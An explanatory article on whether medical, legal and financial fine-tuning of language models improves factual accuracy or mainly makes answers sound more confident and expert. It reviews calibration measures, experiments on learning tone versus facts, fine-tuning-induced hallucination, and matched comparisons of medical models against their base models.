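# Does domain fine-tuning make AI models more accurate, or only make them sound more expert?

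## How specialist models are made, and what accuracy, confidence and register mean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A general-purpose model has learned from text on all subjects. Developers often take such a model, called the base model, and train it further on medical, legal or financial material to produce a specialist model. Domain fine-tuning means any further training of this kind. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern in medicine: after a more capable general-purpose model comes out, someone releases a medical counterpart and reports better performance on medical questions.

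Such training could lower the error rate, or it could leave the errors in place and change only how the answers read. In the second case, the specialist model can do more harm than its base model, because people have less reason to check an answer that sounds like a professional's and so may act on more wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the real danger in law and medicine is mistakes that come with no warning.

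The patient safety organisation ECRI describes one such mistake in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, which announces its list for 2026. ECRI asked a chatbot whether a return electrode, the pad that carries current away from the body during electrosurgery, could go over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI's warning concerns general-purpose chatbots with "expert-sounding" answers, so it isn't evidence about specialist training. But it suggests that general-purpose models already sound fairly expert, and that a developer who makes them sound more expert without adding knowledge worsens an existing problem.

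### Changing the weights, or leaving them alone

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Continued pretraining resumes this procedure on text from one field. According to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), MedFound's developers combined biomedical literature with clinical data for this stage, and EHR-R1's developers used 3.5 million patient records.

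Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The patient presented with polyuria and was started on metformin for type 2 diabetes." Training on it makes "diabetes" more probable after "metformin for type 2", which is medical knowledge, and also makes "presented with" more probable after "the patient", which is medical style. The procedure rewards both in the same way and has no separate score for truth, so it treats a paper whose conclusions later proved wrong the same as a sound one. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on building a specialist model for statistics, says continued pretraining teaches terminology and stylistic coherence as well as domain knowledge. Experiments suggest that models pick up the style more easily than the facts.

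Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of questions and the answers it should give. The software adjusts the weights to make each answer's tokens more probable after its question. The result depends on who wrote the answers. Medical experts wrote or verified them for Google's Med-PaLM models, but expert time is expensive. Ren and colleagues describe a more common method, in which a stronger model writes the answers and the specialist model learns to imitate them. If those answers are crisp and assured, training pushes the specialist model towards the same style, whether or not its weights hold the facts that made the original writer sure.

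Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of giving it a fixed answer to copy. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes this process. The software samples several answers to each question, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the guide's example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") is correct. The other half comes from an LLM judge, a second language model that rates the explanation from 0 to 1. An answer with the wrong verdict can therefore still get up to half the marks for its explanation. Reinforcement learning improves whatever the grader measures, which may not be what a patient or client cares about.

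In preference training, a related method, developers supply a better and a worse answer to the same question and train the model to favour the better one. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends this method for getting "the right tone and style" in chat messages, and reinforcement learning for medical diagnosis and for finding relevant passages in case law. These are a vendor's suggestions for a service it has since closed to new users, but they show that developers can train for tone as a goal of its own.

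Many medical models go through more than one of these stages, typically supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and some developers do not disclose their training data. "Medically fine-tuned" is therefore a loose term, and results for a model trained one way may not apply to a model trained differently.

Retrieval, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt (the text the model receives as input) before the model answers. DrugGPT, for instance, draws on structured drug databases and biomedical literature. If a drug's recommended dose changes, the operator can replace a document instead of retraining the model, and switching the search off restores the original model. However, the search can miss the relevant document, or the model can misread a good one.

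A specialist tool, meaning a product sold for one field, may rely on retrieval, a carefully written prompt, training, or a mixture of these. Self-BioRAG, for example, was fine-tuned to emit special tokens that trigger a search, so its training determines when it looks something up. A prompt alone can also change how a model sounds. An instruction to answer as a senior consultant changes the prose without changing the model's weights, and *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) examines such instructions. An expert-sounding answer is therefore poor evidence that the model was trained on expert material.

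### Four things that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Measuring it requires an outside check, such as an answer key or an expert who marks the answers.

The internal probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. It is the product of each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, here about 0.71. Chatbot users normally don't see any of these numbers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) explains that the same answer gets a different probability after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence rating. Comparing two models this way therefore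 requires measuring both probabilities in the same context.

Stated confidence is how likely a model's text says its answer is to be right, either as a percentage ("I am 80% sure") or as a hedge ("this may be"). Percentages are easy to score, but for hedges, researchers have to assign numbers to the phrases or ask an LLM judge to do it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the wording may reflect a communication style the model has learned rather than how certain it is. This caution applies directly to domain fine-tuning.

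Expert register is the vocabulary, structure and assured tone of a professional, whether or not the content is right. "A nerve in your neck is probably pinched" and "The presentation suggests cervical radiculopathy" make roughly the same claim with roughly the same degree of doubt, but only the second sounds like a doctor. Register overlaps with stated confidence, since an assured tone is part of both, but either can occur without the other. A radiologist who writes "cannot exclude malignancy" is expressing doubt in expert register, and a layperson can express complete certainty in everyday language.

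Each of the four can change while the others stay the same. A model might answer 100 questions about drug doses in plain language and get 70 right.

- A new guideline revises ten of the doses it had right. Its accuracy drops to 60%, although not a word or a weight has changed.
- An engineer sharpens the model's probabilities, so that the likeliest token at each step becomes likelier still. If the model always picks the likeliest token, it writes exactly the same text as before, with a higher internal probability.
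- The company's software stamps "Confidence: 95%" under every answer. Only the stated confidence has moved. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, developed a way to do something comparable inside the model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it rates its confidence.
- A second program rewrites the answers in clinical prose and keeps every dose and every hedge. Only the register has moved. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which generates replies in set styles, one of them "compact expert prose", has a rule of this kind: the style must not cost the answer any fact, step or number it needs.

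In practice, training rarely changes only one of these. Continued pretraining on journal articles could plausibly shift all four at once, and in different directions, which is the reason to measure them separately.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence that tracks correctness from wording that tracks the model's internal confidence. If a model's internal probability for an answer is 0.6 and its output says "certainly", the wording overstates its internal confidence, even if the answer turns out to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures the reader's confidence in the answer separately from the model's.

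### Expected calibration error

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

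ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. All 100 fall into one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.20. If the model then gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that second bin has no gap. Each bin holds half of the 200 answers, so the overall ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10.

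ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If a model gives 100 answers with 50% confidence and 70 are right, its ECE is also 0.20, although underconfidence and overconfidence pose quite different risks. ECE also depends on where the bins are drawn. And a model can have a perfect ECE while being useless as a guide, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. If the model in the first example gave every answer 70% confidence, its ECE would fall to zero, but a reader still couldn't tell which 30 answers to distrust. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the model that always gives 70% confidence, AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

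Training can widen the calibration gap when it rewards right answers regardless of the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard reward in reinforcement learning, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model is rewarded for guessing, however confident it claims to be. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The same guess then earns −0.27 on average if the model states 90% confidence, and 0.09 if it states the true 30%. An answer with probability p of being right can earn at most p squared on average, so the model does best by giving the most likely answer and stating its actual chance of being right. The developer's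 choice of reward can therefore determine whether a specialist model becomes more accurate as it becomes more confident, or only more confident.

### Why the comparison has to be matched

Suppose a company announces that its new medical model scores 80% on a licensing exam, compared with 70% for a well-known general-purpose model from two years earlier. If the new model's base model scores 82% on the same exam, fine-tuning lowered the score by two percentage points, and the apparent gain came entirely from starting with a better model. Beating an older or smaller model doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models also differ in other ways. A matched comparison tests the specialist model against its own base model under equally good conditions.

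Jeong and colleagues reviewed nine medical model families and found that the developers of three had published no comparison with the base model. The developers reported no test of statistical significance for any of the nine. In one case, they had trained their own model on the exam's practice questions and compared it with a rival that had not been trained on them.

Comparing models under equal conditions is hard because small changes in the layout of a prompt can shift a model's score, and the layout that suits one model seldom suits another. A single shared prompt can therefore favour whichever model the researchers tuned it for. Jeong and colleagues searched up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples separately for each model, and chose the combination that scored best on questions kept apart from the final test. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted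 a difference between models only if the middle 95% of the resampled differences were all above or all below zero. They also left out test sets that a specialist model had already seen in training.

Even a well-matched test can mislead researchers about why a model improved. Some medical models were built on a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and their medical training data included conversations. Such a model may score higher because it has learned to answer in the required form, without learning any more medicine. Researchers could check this by giving the same base model a similar amount of conversational training on other subjects. Outsiders often cannot compare a commercial tool with its base model. If the vendor does not name the base model, they can test only the whole product, including its retrieval and prompts, and must guess how much the fine-tuning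 contributed.

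## Experiments that teach a model a tone and a set of facts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 medical answers that all have the measured tone of a senior consultant but state different facts. One pass through the data trains the model on each fact about once and on the tone 1,000 times. The tone is also easier to learn, because the base model has already been trained on plenty of formal medical writing and only has to produce it more often, whereas it has to learn a dose it has never seen from scratch. The model should therefore pick up the tone early in training and from little data, and the facts late or not at all.

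Researchers have tested this mostly with everyday tones and encyclopedia facts, because with those they can control what the model knew beforehand.

### Ten tones and 259 articles

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran one experiment on tone and one on facts, both with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For tone, they took 1,500 short chatbot exchanges about subjects such as food and films and rewrote the chatbot's replies in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and condescending. They fine-tuned a separate model for each tone on roughly 500 to 700 exchanges, with 40 passes through the data. All ten models replied to the same new prompts. Given the ten replies to each prompt, another Google model matched 96.3% of them to the correct tone, compared with an average of 10% for random matching.

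To teach facts, they fine-tuned the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, all describing events after its original training data ended. They asked it exam questions, such as what heat index Iba in the Philippines recorded on 28 April 2024 (53 °C). The model got 11% right.

The gap is striking, but the two tasks differed in more than style and fact. The tone models were trained and tested on chat, while the fact models were trained on articles and tested with exam questions. Each fact model also had to learn hundreds of things, many of them numbers, while each tone model had to learn only one. Zhao and his co-authors therefore ran nearly 4,000 further experiments that varied these conditions separately. They taught models 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, with about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in every format. They also kept only the test questions that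 a model answered reliably when the information was in its prompt.

- **Format:** Question-answer pairs worked best on nearly every test, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst formats. Models trained on question-answer pairs were even better at filling in blanks in articles than models trained on articles.
- **Numbers:** Models retained numbers less well than categories, such as which fossils occur together. Their wrong numbers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude. One model put the donors to a legal defence campaign at 912, when the figure was 578.
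- **Reasoning:** Models that could state a fact often failed to use it as a step in a longer argument, even after training on examples of such arguments.
- **Quantity:** Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the training text grew in proportion.
- **Subject:** Facts about a character the model was to play, such as a park ranger, were not significantly easier than facts about real people or animals.

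Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching style and teaching knowledge are not fundamentally different. A tone is easy to teach because it contains little information, has no numbers in it, and comes in the same format in training and in use. This explanation seems right, but it is discouraging for anyone building a specialist model. Professional knowledge is extensive, full of numbers and mostly written up in documents, so it is hard to teach on all three counts. A reader could also easily miss an error such as a wrong dose of the right order of magnitude.

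### Models trained on ChatGPT's answers

Zhao and his co-authors trained separate models for tone and for facts. An older study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), measured both in the same models. At the time, several groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and many reported that their models nearly equalled ChatGPT. For the study, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built such imitations from GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations.

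About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and they rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Training also brought the style close to ChatGPT's. GPT-4, used as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the base model's outputs, 99% after training on 20 million tokens, and 98% after 150 million, the same share as for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation.

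Factual accuracy did not follow. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 factual question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

When asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, the best imitation of ChatGPT produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

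Ratings improved partly because fine-tuning taught the base models to follow instructions, which they had often failed to do. The lower scores in the middle column don't prove that the models lost knowledge, since Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the chatty training data and a test that requires short answers. The last column shows that fine-tuning on ChatGPT's output could raise factual scores when the training questions resembled the test. The models are very small by today's standards, but the study is still a clear example of a model's tone improving without its accuracy improving.

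Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that teaching a model to imitate a style can itself cause errors. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on about 1,000 long, thorough answers from a dataset that draws on expert internet forums. The model learned to answer at length whether or not it knew enough to do so. Its answers were good when it knew the subject, but when it didn't, it often began correctly and then invented details to make the answer longer. The researchers then had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and fine-tuned the model again. The new model invented less and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, although its answers had less depth. Shortening the training answers also removed some facts the model may not have known, so length may not explain the whole improvement.

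In a medical test from the same paper, the researchers fully retrained one model on 52,000 medical instructions and answers. They lightly adjusted another on 1,000 general ones using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. GPT-4 rated the lightly adjusted model higher for factuality and usefulness on 216 medical questions. This is weak evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models differed in training method as well as data, and the grader was a language model. Ghosh and colleagues themselves say that fine-tuning for a specific field might teach new skills and knowledge. They also report that LoRA mainly changes how sentences begin, but Zhao and his co-authors used it to teach models small sets of facts, so the method isn't limited to style.

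### How unfamiliar facts could teach a model to guess

When developers fine-tune a model on expert answers, those answers usually include facts the base model doesn't know. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and others have suggested that training on such facts teaches the model to make things up.

1. A training example asks where a place called Benedict is, and gives the answer "Hubbard County". The base model has no idea.
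2. The training software makes "Hubbard County" more probable. That makes "I don't know", which would have been the honest answer for this model, less probable.
3. A single example is rarely enough to store the fact. But thousands of such examples share a pattern, which is that a question gets a specific answer with no sign of doubt, and the model can learn this pattern without learning the facts.
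4. A user later asks about another place the model doesn't know, and it names a county.

In the same way, a medical model fine-tuned on expert answers that cite clinical trials could learn to cite trials whether or not they exist.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts leads it to make more errors. To find out what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

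The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. With a half-unknown dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With a dataset of only unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions that the base model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple equation described most of the variation:

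accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

If half the dataset is unknown to the model, learning that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points, which is close to the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy no longer fell with longer training. Over the whole test, it got about 36% of questions right and 22% wrong, and declined to answer 41%. The model trained without these labels got 43% right and 57% wrong. For a lawyer or a doctor, avoiding 35 wrong answers in every hundred questions could well be worth losing seven right ones. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*,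 a 2024 paper from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, also supports the idea that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split training answers into single claims and checked which ones the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall. They then trained three versions of the model, on answers whose factual claims were all known, half known or all unknown to the base model. Every version also saw the same 302 refusals. When asked for 500 short biographies, the all-known model refused 214 times, the half-known model 13 times and the all-unknown model 4 times. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies the all-known model did write, compared with 39.5% for the half-known model and 39.1% for the all-unknown model.

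This fits the guessing mechanism well, since the models were trained on equally many refusals but differed greatly in how often they refused. But the all-known model also produced the fewest correct claims in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the half-known one, so it gained reliability partly by producing fewer claims. Going from half unknown to all unknown made almost no difference to the share of supported claims, so the harm isn't always proportional to the unknown share, although it was for PaLM 2-S.

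### Damage to facts the model already had

Guessing isn't the only candidate explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that new facts damage old ones that the model stores in a similar way. Inside a model, each name corresponds to a list of numbers, and similar names have similar lists. When training teaches the model a new fact about one name, it also shifts the answers for names that overlap with it:

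shift in an old answer ≈ learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap between the two names

To separate this from guessing, the researchers taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real city names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either kind, so both should have made it equally prone to guessing. After training on 10,000 facts, the model's accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 10.3 percentage points with city-like names and 2.1 with codes. After a million facts, it fell by 39 points with city-like names and at most 4 with codes. Names that overlapped with real ones less than the city-like names did, but more than the codes, caused intermediate drops in accuracy.

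This is good evidence that interference causes one kind of error. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning. But many of the people in the biography test were obscure, and interference can't explain errors about facts the model never knew. A learned habit of guessing may well cause those errors, even if interference causes the others.

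Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the damage appears inside the model. They used invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in a question and more to the surrounding words. The damage was worst when one attribute was unfamiliar for every person in the training set, even if the dataset contained few such examples. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

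Developers can also limit the damage during training. Kaplan and his co-authors penalized the model for drifting from the answers an earlier copy of it would have given. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

### Training that does add facts

In ordinary fine-tuning data, the style stays the same from one example to the next while the facts change. Developers can instead have a language model rewrite each document many times, as a paraphrase, a quiz, a timeline or an analogy. Training reinforces the facts because they are repeated in different wording.

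In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used the Wikipedia articles behind a set of obscure questions to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. It answered 7% of the questions correctly before training and 16% after repeated training on the articles. After training on about 4 billion words of varied rewrites of the articles, it answered 66% correctly, matching the base model's score when given the relevant article.

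They also tested the method on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. It raised the score from 6% for the base model to 27%, compared with 10% for repeated training on the filings. The trained model scored 66% on questions that only require finding a piece of information. But when the base model had the right filing in its prompt, it scored 85% on those questions and 44% overall. Training added a lot of knowledge but was less effective than supplying the document.

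The rewriting can be simple. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts, which matched or beat more complex methods when the volume of text was large enough. Accuracy rose with more rewrites. In tests on 200 Wikipedia passages, it was 58.2% with five rewrites per passage and 70.7% with 27. The tests went up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or about 4,000 times the original amount of text.

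A model can also become more accurate without learning any new facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and had it supply the rest. They then asked about the same fact several other ways. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them when answering straight away. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

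Fine-tuning can improve recall too. When Gekhman and his co-authors trained PaLM 2-S on facts it sometimes got right, its accuracy on other facts of that kind was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. The test facts weren't in the training data, so the model had become better at using what it already knew. A medical model that improved this way would be more accurate, even if the training had added no medical knowledge.

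### How far this applies to medicine, law and finance

The findings on tone are probably the most applicable to other fields. A few hundred examples were enough to give Gemini 1.5 Pro a recognisable tone, so a developer should be able to make a model sound expert in any field with little data. The findings on facts suggest that a small fine-tuning run on raw guidelines, judgments or company reports will teach a model little, and that it will learn doses, deadlines and financial figures least well. Interference could be a particular problem with drugs, since many names in the same class share an ending, but none of these experiments tested that.

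We can't tell from these experiments whether a particular specialist model will beat its base model. Zhao and his co-authors used datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expect different patterns in continued pretraining, which uses far more text. None of the experiments tested reinforcement learning on professional cases. Most of the questions required only a single fact, whereas a diagnosis or a legal opinion requires combining many.

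The result will also depend on what the base model already knows. If the strongest general-purpose models have stored widely published medical facts as thoroughly as they have stored Wikipedia, fine-tuning can add little new medical knowledge of that kind and can help mainly with recall. The base model has probably never seen a hospital's own protocols, a company's internal accounts or a guideline published last month. Fine-tuning on this material could add the most knowledge, but it also carries the greatest risk of teaching the model to guess.

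## Ten medical models tested against the models they were built from

Many medical models and their base models are free to download, so outsiders can run the matched comparisons that some developers left out. Jeong and colleagues did this for ten medical language models and two vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The ten language models belong to seven families, including Meditron, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM. Their developers built them from Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3, or from a model by the French company Mistral, and trained most of them further on articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. The "70B" in a name like Meditron-70B means the model has about 70 billion weights.

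Each medical model and its base answered the same questions, drawn from more than 20 text datasets for the language models and eight image datasets for the vision-language models. Many of the text datasets contain exam-style questions, such as MedQA's, which come from medical licensing exams. Eight others ask about clinical notes, for instance whether a patient has diabetes or what an ambiguous acronym means. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered only seven language models and no clinical notes. The notes are an important addition because they are closer to what a hospital would use a model for, and their jargon and grammatical slips make them look quite different from journal articles.

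The researchers tested each model with the prompt that worked best for it. They counted a dataset as a win or a loss for the medical model only if the difference between the two models was statistically significant, and otherwise as a tie.

| Questions | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam-style, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
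| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Images, no examples | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Images, three examples | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes when given three examples, losing 56.7% of comparisons, but that is 17 of only 30 comparisons. In five of the eight datasets, the notes were too long to fit in most of the models' context windows along with three examples. That left three datasets for ten models, and two of the three test only acronyms. Without examples, the medical models won 21 of 75 comparisons, tied 27 and lost 27.

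Some of the losses also had little to do with medical knowledge. Each model had to write out the right option, and the researchers marked it wrong if it repeated the whole list or wrote something irrelevant. BioMedGPT-LM-7B often refused to answer questions about clinical notes or gave irrelevant replies, and it lost to its base model on all eight datasets. The researchers then limited each model's output to the option letters and took the most probable letter as its answer. Under this rule, BioMedGPT-LM-7B won on four datasets, tied on one and lost on three. Across all the medical models, on exam questions given without examples, the results changed to 16.9% wins, 68.5% ties and 14.6% losses. So there is good evidence that medical training rarely improved these models' answers, but much weaker evidence that it reduced their medical knowledge.

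One exception was BioMistral-7B, the only medical model that won more often than it lost on exam questions both with and without examples, though its scores were fairly low. On clinical notes without examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won on seven of the eight datasets and Med42-v1-70B on six, and neither lost on any. On some datasets they beat their base model by around 20 percentage points. But both started from the version of Llama 2 without instruction training, so Jeong and colleagues think the gains may be overestimates.

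### Training both models on the same task

A hospital with its own labelled examples could fine-tune a model for its exact task. Medical pretraining might provide a better starting point for this, even if the medical model is no better without fine-tuning. To test this, Jeong and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions, then compared them again.

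On exam-style questions, the medical models now won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the study that medical training had added something useful. On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties, with five wins and two losses. Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B tied with their base model on all eight datasets. Their earlier lead disappeared once the base model had been fine-tuned on the task, as one would expect if the lead had come mostly from knowing how to respond. But the fine-tuning could also have made up for a gap in knowledge, so this isn't conclusive.

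The gains on exam questions may be small because the base models had already been trained on much of the same material. Common collections of pretraining text include PubMed articles, although outsiders can't check exactly what Meta or Mistral used. The two OpenBioLLM models, which were built from Llama 3, beat their base models less often than most of the models built from the older Llama 2 did. This is consistent with general-purpose models learning more medicine with each generation.

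### How the same models can look like a success

Jeong and colleagues found no published comparison with the base model for three families, OpenBioLLM, Clinical-Camel and BioMedGPT-LM, which included four of the ten language models. Only the developers of BioMistral and Meditron had accounted for the effect of the prompt, and only partly.

To find out how much separate prompts and significance tests matter, the researchers scored the models again without either. They gave both models in each pair the prompt that worked best for the medical model, and counted any lead as a win, however small. The table shows the medical models' share of wins when the prompts had no worked examples.

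| Questions | Separate prompts, significance test | Medical model's prompt, no test |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

The choice of prompt alone can reverse a result. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its exam comparisons against Llama 2 and lost 36.4%. When both models got the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel-70B, it won 54.5% and lost none, with the significance test still applied. For one dataset, the two models' best prompts had the same instruction and medical question and differed mainly in punctuation. Clinical-Camel-70B did best with asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while Llama 2 did best with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it.

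Leaving out the significance test inflates the number of wins in a different way. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, the size of one of the genetics test sets. They are both right or both wrong on 80 of them. Only the medical model is right on 12, and only the base model is right on 8, so the medical model leads by 4 percentage points. If we resample the questions many times, the lead falls between about −5 and +13 points in 95% of cases. That range includes zero, so the test counts the result as a tie. Without the test, it would count as a win. Two equally good models almost never get the same score, so a medical model that is no better than its base model will still come out ahead on about half of all datasets by luck. LLaVA-Med-7B, one of the vision-language models, won one of eight image datasets with the test and five without it, using the same prompts.

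A developer can therefore publish a table of correct numbers in which the medical model leads on most benchmarks, even though the training made no measurable difference. Using larger models doesn't solve the problem. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing one separating character in the prompt produced a spread of about 46% in the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad knowledge test, and that Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than the 8B version.

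The careful method may be unrealistic, since nobody with a question about their medicine tries 110 versions of the prompt first. A medical model that did well with any reasonable wording would be more useful than its base, even if their best scores were equal. Jeong and colleagues concede that people using a model without examples may have no test questions on which to tune the prompt. The search also slightly favored the base model. Where developers had recommended a layout for their medical model, the researchers kept it and varied only the examples, which gave the base model more chances to improve. This can't have mattered much for BioMistral-7B, which had a recommended layout and still did better than the other medical models. A stricter analysis would probably have found even fewer wins, since the researchers didn't correct for running so many tests. If the models were equally good,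 about two of 89 exam comparisons would be significant wins for the medical model by chance, and the medical models had only eight such wins when the prompts contained no examples.

### Summaries, patient records and billing codes

Answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of what doctors might want from a model. In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 medical models with general-purpose counterparts on six clinical tasks, several of which require writing. Three use short texts: judging whether one statement follows from another in a clinical note, summarising patients' questions, and listing a patient's problems. The other three use long documents: answering questions about patient records, answering patients' questions about hospital discharge summaries in simple language, and assigning diagnosis and procedure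 codes from ICD-10, a classification with more than 70,000 codes that hospitals use for records and billing.

The paper's abstract reports a decline in 11 of the 12 models, which sounds worse than it was because it counts every model that did worse on at least one task. Four did worse on every task they took. One, a version of BioMistral-7B whose developers had merged its weights with those of its base model, did better on all six. The averages are more informative, particularly when compared with the gains on exam questions that earlier evaluations had reported for the same models. The table shows some of these figures, in percentage points.

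| Medical model | Exam questions | Short clinical tasks | Long clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Med42-8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Aloe-8B | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |

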